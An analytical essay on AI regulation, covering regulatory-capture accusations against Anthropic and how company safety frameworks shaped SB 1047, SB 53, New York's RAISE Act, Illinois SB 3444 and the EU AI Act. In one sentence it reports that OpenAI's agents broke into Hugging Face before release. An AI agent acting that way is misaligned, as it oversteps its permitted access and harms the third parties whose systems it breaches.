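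In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks invests in startups, so he also has money at stake.

### Why a company might want a costly rule

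The economist George Stigler set out the standard version of this argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit. A government can subsidise an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Each company stands to gain a lot, so it has good reason to organise and lobby. The cost is spread across millions of customers, who each lose too little to oppose the rules.

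Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits and farmers wanted high ones. Limits tended to be higher in states where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried freight too far for trucks to compete seriously. He also cited the airlines, an example that Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) uses against Anthropic, noting that the Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new major long-distance airline in 40 years. But the board could directly decide who was allowed to fly. A law that makes companies publish documents gives nobody that power, so if it keeps competitors out, it must do so through the cost of complying.

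*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Steven Salop and David Scheffman, 1983) describes how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more.

In a hypothetical example, a law costs every AI developer $5 million a year for testing, lawyers and outside evaluators. That is 10% of revenue for a developer with $50 million in revenue, and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. If the small developer had an 8% profit margin before the law, it now loses money. If it closes and the large developer picks up half its sales, the large developer gains $25 million a year in revenue. If it earns a 20% profit on those sales, it recovers the $5 million, and a second similar closure would make it more profitable than it was before the law.

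In 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media, Mark Zuckerberg said that a company as large as Facebook had the resources to follow more rules, while a new one might find it harder (quoted in Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!*, 2026). The European Union's data-protection law, which took effect that year, provides some evidence of this. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites' use of outside technology vendors for European visitors fell by 15% within a week, and that websites were more likely to drop small vendors. A rule can therefore help large companies even if they didn't lobby for it.

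### Whom the thresholds exempt

That European law covered small companies too. California's SB 53 covers only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it reserves its heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The small developer in the example would avoid nearly all of the cost. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $5 million is about 1% of revenue, which is a nuisance but unlikely to put it out of business.

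In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei 2025), Anthropic's chief executive replied to Sacks that the company had supported this exemption to protect startups and had proposed an early version of it. He slightly overstated the exemption, since smaller developers above the compute threshold still have some duties, such as reporting serious incidents. In July 2025, Anthropic had also suggested a much lower cut-off of about $100 million in revenue, at which the hypothetical cost would be 5% of revenue.

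The compute threshold alone excludes most startups from the rules. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. Anyone who can pay that can probably find another $5 million. But the threshold will protect fewer startups as chips improve. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, the same training would cost about $24 million after five years, and many more companies could afford to exceed the threshold.

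Ball would avoid this problem by regulating companies rather than models, which would also cover a company's research practices and internal processes. A revenue threshold partly solves the problem, since revenue does not get cheaper to earn, but a startup can still reach it quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025, doubling about every three months. A startup growing that fast could hire its first compliance lawyer at half the threshold and be fully covered within a few months.

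Sacks has a stronger case against the federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026. The bill sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his October post, in which he accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion article that takes his side, the leading models now use about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. At the chip prices above, training at 10²⁵ would cost only $14 million, so an annual cost of $5 million would be a serious burden.

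The bill would cover fewer startups if it also has a financial threshold. Anthropic based the draft on its June framework, which applied only to companies with $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. That condition would exempt small startups however low the compute threshold was. It could still cover a well-funded startup that has no sales but spends heavily on research, the kind most likely to challenge Anthropic. But the $5 million compliance cost would be at most 0.5% of that startup's research budget, so it would hardly stop the company.

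Delaying a newcomer's first release could hurt it more than the cost of compliance. In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposed body that would test and approve models before release, an idea he attributed to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. If a newcomer spent $1 billion a year and had nothing to sell until a regulator approved its first model, a three-month wait would cost it $250 million. That is 50 times the hypothetical $5 million compliance bill, and established companies could keep selling their older models in the meantime. This is a good objection to a slow licensing system, but it doesn't apply to SB 53, which requires no approval before release.

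### Open models

Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can download a model and change it. They are affected more by what a law requires them to control than by the cost of paperwork. Ball notes that they often can't monitor how people use their models. They also can't guarantee that safeguards will stay in place, because someone with the weights can remove them, often with very little computing power.

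An open developer can comply with a disclosure law by describing these limits honestly, but no amount of money would let it meet a requirement that safeguards keep working after release. Townhall identifies Meta as the competitor most exposed to federal approval of models, because its open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Unlike the small developer in the example, Meta could easily pay for audits, since it made more than $60 billion in profit last year. Its disadvantage would come from how it releases models.

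Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from such a law because they sell access to models that they mostly keep on servers they control. But the law could also have a sound safety reason, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it. In 2025, Ball thought that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change.

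Sacks has raised separate concerns about startups that build on other companies' open models. In July 2026 he gave two examples, Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, which he said had both further trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on their own data. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he accused Anthropic of wanting to cut off this competition by having Chinese models treated as products of intellectual-property theft. He later wrote, in criticism of the draft bill quoted by OhmyNews, that a startup that fine-tunes an open model above the 10²⁵ line "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime".

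Legislators can prevent that with a separate threshold for modifications. The final version of SB 1047 would have counted a fine-tuned model as a new regulated model only if the modification itself used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Most startups that adapt an open model spend far less.

### What Anthropic replied

Clark called the original accusation "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company, Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. In a fuller reply, Amodei added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. That is true of startups that build products on Claude,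 but Anthropic could still want startups that train competing frontier models to fail.

Amodei knew of the suspicion before Sacks's post. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, he said the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In August 2026 he went further and wrote that Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that would slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage.

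Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, defends regulation by comparing AI companies with restaurants. Large chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison shows that an advantage for large companies is not enough reason to reject a rule. It is weaker evidence of how many competitors frontier AI could lose, because restaurants are cheap to open and frontier AI has only a few developers.

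Concentration in the AI industry would also not prove that the largest companies had captured its regulators. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that the market for the most advanced models tends towards monopoly even without regulation, because training a model costs a great deal, serving each extra customer costs little, and a company's average cost therefore falls as it grows. Like Sacks, they worry that dominant companies could lobby to keep competitors out, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion about regulation. They want antitrust authorities to protect new entrants, and they want regulators to hold the leading developers to safety and quality standards, because weak competition gives customers little power to demand them.

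The dispute changed in September, when Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development and wanted government help in discussing how. Companies that jointly restrict output can form a cartel, which is one of the benefits Stigler thought industries sought from the state. Sacks replied "go ahead", in a response reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI led the field and could slow down without new regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. He said this would earn them goodwill, but that he would otherwise regard their proposals as another attempt at capture. But he also suggested that the two could agree not to build superintelligence, and an agreement between the two leading competitors to hold back a product raises the antitrust question.

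Sacks also said that METR, which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, was not independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. This objection deserves an answer whatever Anthropic's motives, because an evaluator with close ties to one developer should not check that developer or its competitors. However, METR questioned Anthropic's judgement on automated research in 2026.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, Common Dreams reports. The delay partly meets Sacks's test, but Sacks had already argued that slowing down was good business, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to lawsuits. He was not persuaded and wrote, "Is Dario unaware of what his own lobbyists have been pushing for?" in a post quoted in Freedom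 Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026).

### How to tell self-interest from concern

A company may lobby for a safety bill because it fears a catastrophe, because it fears competition, or both. The timing of Anthropic's requests doesn't show which matters more. Anthropic asked for stricter rules as its annualised revenue rose from $7 billion in October 2025 to a reported $65 billion the following August, but more capable models bring in more money and also create more danger. OhmyNews finds it suspicious that Amodei's November essay followed the release of a strong competitor, Google's Gemini 4. A company losing its lead would gain from a slowdown that applied to everyone, but it would also lose more by delaying its own next model.

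Anthropic's position on provisions that would cost it more than its rivals is better evidence. Townhall argues that a large company easily absorbs the fixed cost of audits, while its liability grows with what its products do, and it criticised Amodei's September essay for not mentioning product liability. In November, Amodei opposed any weakening of existing liability, which counts in Anthropic's favour, although defending existing law is a smaller concession than asking for new liability.

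Private drafts are also more revealing than essays, because a company writes them for the legislators it hopes will act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the leaked draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and put Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety. Sacks thought it covered too many companies. Both could be right. A bill that requires little of the leading companies, extends the same requirements to many smaller ones and stops states from requiring more is close to what Stigler's theory would predict.

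Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft after it leaked. In remarks quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called the draft a translation of ideas the company had promoted openly for months and promised changes on preemption. He responded to four main criticisms, none of which concerned the 10²⁵ threshold.

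Disagreement among the largest developers is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that safety rules mainly protect large developers from small ones. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. All three companies could afford this, so they would have good reason to agree on the rule if it mainly protected them from smaller developers. Anthropic might still gain an advantage over Google and OpenAI, because it has already begun working with embedded evaluators and might have less to change.

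The most useful test of Anthropic's motives would be to offer it a bill that kept the safety requirements but removed the advantage over smaller competitors. Congress could charge developers for evaluations in proportion to their revenue, or pay for newcomers' evaluations with public money. A company worried about catastrophe would lose nothing it cared about, but one seeking protection from competitors would have a reason to object. Raising the compute threshold to 10²⁷ operations would be a less reliable test. Some very capable models have needed much less training compute than earlier thresholds assumed, so a company could oppose the higher threshold because it was sincerely concerned about safety.

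## Whether company frameworks strengthened or limited state laws

Since 2024, AI developers have written to state officials about state bills. Several of the letters are public, so readers can compare what a company asked for with how the bill's text changed. The letters also show how companies use their own safety frameworks when they argue about a law.

### SB 1047 and the duty to write a protocol

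California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol", and publish it with any sensitive parts removed.

Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), developers would have chosen their own tests and safeguards, but the state would have set the goal. A developer's safety protocol had to include protections that, if they worked, would satisfy a duty to take reasonable care against "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered cyberattacks on infrastructure, and crimes by models acting with little human oversight, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in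 damage. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it.

The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation. He could also have sought a penalty, but only if the violation had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations, or $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest model covered.

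A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared the developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. One company's careful framework could therefore have raised the legal standard for its competitors, and the standard could have fallen if the leading companies had all weakened their frameworks.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for in 2024

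Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, offering to support the bill if the legislature made a long list of changes. It pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the coding startup Magic already had frameworks, and that 16 companies had promised in Seoul to publish them. Anthropic had applied its policy to two major product launches and found it a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a model covered by the bill.

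Anthropic also drew on its experience with its own policy to argue that the state should not judge the contents of companies' frameworks. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, yet the first launch still revealed many ambiguities. It called such policies "wet clay" and warned that detailed rules could lock the industry into poor practices. Before a catastrophe, it wanted the state to step in only if a company failed to publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk.

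In return, Anthropic accepted more liability after a catastrophe. A company whose weak protocol contributed to one would share responsibility, even if a terrorist had misused the model. Anthropic called this the core of its proposal. A developer could write a weak framework, but victims could later use it against the developer in court.

Wiener amended SB 1047 on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for a group that supported the bill, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. According to Calvin, Wiener dropped a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division, moved its main tasks to an existing agency and removed the threat of perjury charges. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Wiener also limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger and made the quality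 of a developer's protocol a factor in judging whether it had taken reasonable care.

Anthropic had asked for most of these changes. Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, described them as taking the company's advice, and Wiener said he had addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry". But he rejected some of the company's requests, keeping the 72-hour deadline instead of extending it to 15 days and retaining a rule that cloud companies check who was buying large amounts of computing power. He also made the rules for auditors binding and added penalties for auditors who lied.

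The earlier text would have required developers to send their full protocols and audit reports to the Frontier Model Division. One amendment would instead have had them publish edited versions and let the attorney general request the originals. The public would have learned more, but no specialist agency would have been responsible for reading every protocol.

Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and what Anthropic had suggested, and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company made a better case for a law than it had made to the committee, arguing that some companies still had no framework, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. It warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and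 face nothing worse than public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability or regulated insurance.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated the same day. The company had published its Preparedness Framework eight months earlier, but the letter did not mention it. OpenAI instead cited its voluntary commitments to the White House, which it said had reinforced its existing practices, and federal bills it supported. It described the commitments as part of President Biden's executive order, although the companies had made them three months before he signed it. OpenAI used these commitments to argue that the federal government was already dealing with the problem and that California should not legislate.

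Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although OpenAI's letter objected to state officials enforcing rules on national-security risks and warned that companies might leave California, it did not argue that developers would struggle to write or follow a protocol.

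Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern, ThePrint reports. Google had published a framework by then. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI had not, but Musk supported the bill. With so few companies, it is hard to see any link between having a framework and accepting a legal duty to have one.

### The veto

The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

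In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system.

Newsom's message offers little evidence that company disclosures persuaded him a law was unnecessary. He did not cite any company's framework or voluntary commitments, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, disagreeing with people who thought California had no role in risks that affect national security. He said a California-only approach might be justified if Congress failed to act.

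Newsom may have had reasons for the veto beyond the one he gave in his message. Nancy Pelosi and other Californian members of Congress had urged him to veto the bill. His stated reason also fits poorly with his decision a year later to sign SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The two bills differ mainly in what they require of companies above that threshold.

### SB 53 and what it took from company practice

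In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The companies' documents therefore helped the case for a law, because they showed that publishing a framework was practical and the differences between them were a reason to require one.

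The bill became less demanding as it moved through the legislature. A version from the summer of 2025 would have made developers state capability thresholds in both their protocols and their reports on individual models. It would also have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer and required outside audits from 2030. Amendments on 5 September removed the audits. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that they also replaced the attorney general's power with an annual report to the legislature recommending changes. Lawmakers renamed the "safety and security protocols" as "frontier AI frameworks", which is closer to the industry's own term, and required them only of large developers.

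OpenAI had by then written to Newsom, asking him to count the European code of practice or a federal safety agreement as compliance with state rules. The company argued that the code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California", PYMNTS reported. In a post about the letter, OpenAI compared a patchwork of state rules to state laws holding back the transistor during the space race.

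If the requirements really were similar, OpenAI would have lost little by following both. The important difference was enforcement, because California would have had to accept a company's signature on another party's agreement and might have been unable to act if the company broke its framework. The legislature adopted only a much narrower version of the idea, which allows the state's emergency office to let developers report incidents under a federal rule instead, provided that rule is roughly as strict or stricter.

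OpenAI also clashed with Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors. Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a for-profit business, and as part of that lawsuit OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered one of the subpoenas to the home of Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel. In October, after Newsom had signed SB 53, Calvin said publicly that OpenAI had demanded his private messages about the bill, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics.

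OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode. Encode denied that Musk was funding it. Funding was a fair question in that lawsuit, but it is harder to see why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill. The subpoena did not stop SB 53, but the bill's text would not show whether the subpoena discouraged others from working on similar bills.

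Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the rewrite. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* reports that the company said the bill would require standards it already followed. Anthropic argued that without a law, competition might push developers to weaken their safety work and publish less about it. IAPP adds that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill, but trade groups did. The Chamber of Progress called its restrictions "sweeping". Trade groups can spare their members the embarrassment of opposing a safety bill themselves, but IAPP does not show that OpenAI or Meta asked for this.

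The law that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 15 days. With each new frontier model, they must publish the results of their risk assessments, say whether outside evaluators took part, and describe the steps they took under their framework. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a developer that already discloses this information in a system card has complied. For these companies, the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory. Its additions include protection for employees who report dangers and a requirement to send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally.

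The comparison with Anthropic's letter of July 2024 shows how far California had moved in a year.

| What Anthropic asked for in July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Companies decide what goes into a protocol | They choose the methods, but must take reasonable care | They choose the substance; the law lists the topics |
| Before a catastrophe, the state acts mainly against failures to publish or follow a protocol, and lies about it | Fines only after harm or in imminent danger; court orders available for other violations | Fines for failing to publish, follow or report, and for false statements |
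| No new specialist regulator | Frontier Model Division dropped; a nine-member board kept | None |
| 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
| No duty on cloud companies to check large customers | Duty kept | No such duty |
| The quality of a protocol affects liability for a catastrophe | Yes | No |

Anthropic eventually got almost everything on this list, including transparency, but not the last item, liability, which it had called the core of its proposal. The result is still stronger than what Anthropic warned Newsom about in 2024, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in this respect, since California does not have to wait for harm or an imminent threat. But a developer can still reduce its legal risk by promising little, and SB 53 does not direct courts to judge a framework's quality.

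### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The version it passed was closer to SB 1047. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and it banned them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That month, Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote that the company had taken no official position on the bill, but that he worried it was broad enough to hurt smaller companies.

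Technology companies lobbied against the bill while Governor Kathy Hochul decided whether to sign it. She took almost all the time the law allowed, and first proposed replacing nearly the whole text with that of California's SB 53. Legislators objected, and the two sides agreed on a version based on SB 53. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would pass the agreed changes in the new year.

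The changes removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. They also replaced the computing budget with California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, which addressed the concern about smaller companies. But New York kept some stricter terms. Developers have 72 hours to report most incidents, and they must describe their precautions "in detail", whereas California requires them to describe their "approach". The state will also have an AI office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the result.

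The RAISE Act is the best evidence from the states that a disclosure law can limit a stricter one. Company frameworks helped shape SB 53, which then gave Hochul a milder text that another large state had already enacted, so she could ask for uniform rules without drafting an alternative. But Newsom had vetoed a similar bill when no milder one was available, and without SB 53 Hochul might have done the same. If so, SB 53 made it possible for the RAISE Act to become law but also led to the loss of its strongest provision.

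### Illinois and the liability shield

One Illinois bill would have limited AI developers' liability if they published safety frameworks and met other conditions. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows that a developer would not have been liable for critical harms caused by its frontier model if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had met the bill's other conditions, including publishing safety, security and transparency reports on its website.

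OpenAI supported the bill. Several policy experts considered it more extreme than anything the company had backed before, according to *It's just a bill* (2026), an account in the Illinois political newsletter Capitol Fax that relies on reporting by Wired. OpenAI had previously focused on opposing bills that would make developers liable for harm.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose classifiers block 99% of requests for help with a dangerous virus, publishes its reports and releases the model. An attacker then gets past the classifiers and kills thousands of people. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims' families could argue that a reasonable developer would have insisted on blocking 99.9%. Under SB 3444's shield, they would instead have to show that the company meant to cause the harm or was reckless, which roughly means that it knew about a serious risk and ignored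 it. The company's report might help the families by showing what it knew, but it might also help the company by showing that its staff had considered the risk and taken steps to reduce it.

Although the two companies produce similar documents, Anthropic's 2024 proposal for California would have had nearly the opposite effect to SB 3444, which would have made publishing such documents part of a developer's defence. Under Anthropic's proposal, a court would have considered the protocol's quality, and a weak protocol would have made the developer more likely to be held liable.

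SB 3444 also resembled OpenAI's request to Newsom. According to BillTrack50, a developer could have met the publication requirements by agreeing to follow European safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The Illinois law would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. California had refused a broad version of this idea six months earlier. The resemblance explains why OpenAI liked the Illinois bill, though it doesn't prove that the company wrote it.

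In Illinois, OpenAI supported SB 3444, which included a liability shield, while Anthropic backed a rival bill. SB 3444 went to the Senate's AI and Social Media committee on 18 February, with a committee deadline of 24 April, but the state's main measure on frontier developers became SB 315, which includes independent audits from 2028. By June, OpenAI was citing SB 315 as one of the models for a federal law, so in about four months it had moved from supporting a liability shield to supporting outside checks.

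SB 1047 would have started audits in 2026, two years before the Illinois audits. The effect of the Illinois audits will depend on whether the auditors can judge if a framework is adequate or only if the developer follows it.

### California returns to auditors

OpenAI also changed its position in California. On 22 August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it asked legislators to extend SB 53 to the monitoring of models during training and testing, and to add stronger cybersecurity rules (Goryachev, 2026). The request made sense because the model involved had not been released. SB 53 covers some internal use, but its detailed public reports are due when a model is released, so they could not have warned anyone about this one.

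Goryachev writes that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed, while IAPP found no public opposition. OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom may explain the difference, since the company asked for an easier way to comply rather than a veto.

Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, offers a less flattering explanation of OpenAI's changes. OpenAI supports state laws and wants mandatory federal rules, while its president helps fund a super PAC that wants to override the states. Stan argues that these positions are consistent if the company's main concern is "who holds the pen". This explanation fits the letters well, since OpenAI has usually preferred rules based on documents it wrote or agreements it chose to sign. It fits the latest request less well, because monitoring during training would be a new burden prompted by OpenAI's own failure.

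The September 2026 bills concern who checks the companies. SB 813 lets the state approve outside assessors, while AB 1405 would put auditors on a state register. Both address a problem with SB 1047, which would have required annual audits before there was an established profession to carry them out. But SB 53 as enacted does not require developers to hire outside assessors, and a list of approved ones has little effect without that requirement.

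### What the sequence can prove

The California and New York texts show how the main powers changed between what legislatures passed and what governors accepted.

| Text | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Can the state stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, passed August 2024, vetoed | The developer, within a legal duty of reasonable care | An outside auditor each year; the attorney general | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Yes, through a ban on unreasonably risky releases and court orders |
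| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | The developer, subject to a ban on unreasonably risky releases | The attorney general | $10 million, then $30 million | Yes, through the ban |
| SB 53, enacted September 2025 | The developer | The attorney general, helped by incident reports and whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | The law gives no such power |
| RAISE Act, as agreed December 2025 | The developer, "in detail" | A new state office; the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | The ban is gone |

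Illinois SB 315 differs from the two enacted laws mainly in its outside audits. SB 813 gives California a way to approve assessors but doesn't change who writes a framework.

Published frameworks strengthened these laws by giving legislators an existing practice to require. The laws then made it harder for companies to abandon the practice quietly and let states penalize those that broke their commitments, as critics soon accused several of doing under SB 53. But the frameworks also made it easier for legislators to accept weaker requirements. Each enacted law let developers decide how much risk to accept, which was Anthropic's position in July 2024 and how the voluntary frameworks had always worked.

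But two legislatures voted to ban dangerous releases after the leading companies had published their frameworks, which does not fit the theory that frameworks made legislators lose interest in stricter rules. The bans failed when the bills reached the governors. If the companies' documents reduced the demand for binding rules, they did so among a few governors and their advisers, whose discussions are mostly private. The return of audits in 2026 also shows that a state can go further after passing a disclosure law, although it took stronger models and a serious break-in to bring audits back.

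None of this proves that lobbying caused any particular change. Anthropic asked Wiener to drop SB 1047's rule on uniform pricing, and he did, but Calvin says startups and other large companies had complained about it too. Groups speaking for startups had also attacked the perjury provision. When several groups ask for the same amendment, the final text doesn't show which of them persuaded Wiener, or whether he had already changed his mind.

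The 15-day reporting deadline looks like better evidence of Anthropic's influence because it is so specific. Anthropic asked for it unsuccessfully in 2024, and SB 53 later included it. However, the European Union's AI Act had already set a 15-day limit for reporting many serious incidents involving high-risk systems, so California's drafters could have taken the number from there. New York chose 72 hours, which Anthropic had called too short, but the company still supported that law.

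Hochul had several reasons to copy California. Companies were lobbying her, a uniform rule would be cheaper to follow, and Trump had signed his order against state AI laws eight days before she signed the bill. Any of these, alone or in combination, could have persuaded her.

A company may also ask for what it expects to get. Amodei has said that Anthropic's early requests reflected what seemed politically possible. If he was right about the politics, the enacted laws would have resembled Anthropic's requests even if no legislator had read its letters. Comparing letters with bills can rule out some claims of influence, such as the idea that OpenAI won the exemption it wanted from SB 53. Showing that a letter changed a vote or a clause would require evidence from inside the negotiations, such as earlier drafts, staff emails or testimony from the negotiators.

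## Whether company frameworks strengthened or limited the European rules

The European Union agreed on binding duties for the most capable AI models before any American state did, and companies lobbied over those duties for about three years. Some of this lobbying can be followed closely because the European Commission, the EU's executive, must release many of its records on request.

### OpenAI's 2022 paper

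The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act reserved the strictest duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and education. Legislators then considered treating general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves, which would have made their developers responsible for transparency, traceability and human oversight.

OpenAI met Commission officials in June 2022 and sent them a seven-page paper that September. TIME published the paper in June 2023 with *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). The company argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It asked legislators to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work, saying that a labelling rule elsewhere in the AI Act was enough. It also wanted permission to make urgent safety updates without a long official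 assessment, and exemptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check.

OpenAI supported these requests by describing its safety practices at length. It banned images of specific people, told users they were dealing with an AI, and was developing tools to detect AI-generated images. It called this approach "industry-leading" and worried that the Act might treat all its general-purpose systems as high-risk anyway. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, summarised the message as "trust us to self-regulate". That is a fair reading of this part of the paper, and OpenAI used its voluntary commitments in much the same way against SB 1047 two years later. The request about safety updates was more reasonable, since the danger remains while a company waits for approval to fix it.

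The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same result. Vipra and Korinek note that the two companies wanted the duties to fall on businesses that build products with a model instead of on its developer. Parliament also created separate duties for "foundation models", including risk assessments. OpenAI said it supported the new category. In May, Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, but he had also warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's rules. He soon withdrew the warning.

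### The push for codes of conduct

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the duties on foundation models with codes of conduct. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that their joint paper proposed no penalties at first. Developers would have had to write model cards, which are short descriptions of a model much like system cards, according to TechInformed. The three governments argued that the danger came from how people used AI rather than from the technology itself.

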